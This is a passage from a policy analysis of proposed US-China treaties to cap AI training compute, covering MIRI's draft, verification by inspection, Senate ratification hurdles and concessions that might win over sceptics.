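Companies in both countries have already trained far larger models. DeepSeek-R1, from a Chinese company, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. By 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ operations each, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026).

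Groups of chips equal to more than 16 H100s would have to be kept in monitored buildings. Sixteen H100s would need about 18 days to reach the amount of compute that requires approval, and almost five years to reach the amount that is banned. Anyone trying to cheat with a group small enough to escape monitoring would therefore need a long time, or many such groups working together.

Scher and colleagues estimate that better training methods cut the operations needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year, so after five years 10²⁴ operations would achieve what now takes about 240 times as many. They would therefore also restrict research into better training methods and more efficient chips. Washington may find this harder to accept than the cap, because inspectors would interview scientists and American universities would have to stop publishing some kinds of work.

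The training limits are equal, so they satisfy Jackson's rule, but Scher and colleagues admit that their plan "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". This slightly overstates the loss, because both countries could go on using the models and chips they already had, and the United States has more of both. China could not train new models large enough to match the best existing American ones. The United States would mainly lose the chance to extend its lead, as it would have under the test ban. Beijing would also notice that the limits preserve an American advantage, as India did with the test ban.

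The draft gives China a direct say over some American research. An executive council, whose only members at first would be the United States and China, would decide by unanimous consent. A training run between the two thresholds would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, even for a medical model. A new technical body could change the thresholds unless a council member vetoed the change, so an American President could agree to tighter limits without returning to the Senate. Senators have often used conditions to prevent this and would probably do so here.

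Inspections would cause another dispute. MIRI models its proposed short-notice inspections on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the 1998 law that implements the convention in the United States lets the President refuse an inspection that could threaten national security. If Congress copied that provision, China would surely want the same right, and each side could then keep inspectors out of the buildings that worried the other most.

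Two years earlier, Miotti and Wasil (2023) proposed a simpler treaty in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. The treaty would ban developing AI systems with more than a set amount of compute anywhere in the world. Like the MIRI draft, it would apply the same ceiling to everyone and leave countries with unequal numbers of chips.

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2023) proposes a new international agency, founded by the countries that make advanced chips, which would agree compute limits with them. Those limits would then "take legal force" in each country. American law would have to allow for this in advance, so Congress would approve the procedure without knowing the cap. Member countries would also withhold advanced chips from countries that stayed out. If China joined, it could argue that the United States had no further reason to deny it chips, reopening the dispute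 over export controls.

MIRI's summary includes a path to adoption but does not mention the Senate, although MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* says that members of both houses of Congress have asked its staff which legislation would help. On that path, the two governments would first promise not to use AI for attacks, such as on critical infrastructure, then set up secure channels and warn each other of large training runs, and only later negotiate limits. By November 2026 they had agreed on an incident channel, part of the second step, but had not agreed to report training runs. Without those reports, neither could know whether the other was keeping to a limit.

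### What supporters might offer

Senators have not bargained over a compute agreement, so estimates of what sceptics would want are inferences from earlier treaties and the positions above.

Supporters could start by limiting training runs without limiting the total stock of chips, which would avoid most of Trump's "trillions of dollars" objection. The cap could also start higher than MIRI's and fall in stages, though some supporters would find it hard to accept a weaker cap at first.

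They could also offer inspections before limits. Estimates of China's compute vary by more than a factor of two, so American officials would learn something valuable even if the two sides never agreed on a cap. A sceptic could vote for inspections without trusting China. China would have less reason to agree, since it would give up secrecy in exchange for a promise to negotiate.

A time limit might also help, because the test ban's permanence put off some senators in 1999. Congress could approve a compute cap for five years and require a new vote to extend it. MIRI, by contrast, wants a halt that could last for decades. Its draft agreement requires a country to give a year's notice before leaving, and during that year the other members could act to ensure that the country did not keep the capacity to build superintelligence. Many senators would object that these terms gave a country hardly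 any right to leave.

The long notice period has a purpose, though. A country that kept 300,000 H100s could train a model at a thousand times MIRI's limit in about 100 days once the cap ended. The United States could start many more such runs at once than China. An easy exit would therefore reassure American sceptics and worry Beijing for the same reason.

Money helped to win votes for New START, and a compute agreement could come with its own spending package. Funding defences against AI-assisted cyberattacks would be sensible, because it would somewhat weaken Bessent's argument that American labs must stay at the frontier to protect the country from Chinese models. Inspection equipment would also be worth funding. Subsidies for new chip factories would please more members of Congress, but they would help companies exceed the cap if it lapsed, and so could lose votes among the agreement's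 strongest supporters.

Sceptics would probably value a promise to keep the export controls more than any other concession. The government would give up nothing by making it, and large majorities have voted to tighten the controls. But China's foreign and commerce ministries objected when Washington restricted rented chips on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). An American President who made this promise to the Senate would have to persuade Xi to accept an equal limit while the United States kept trying to hold China below it.
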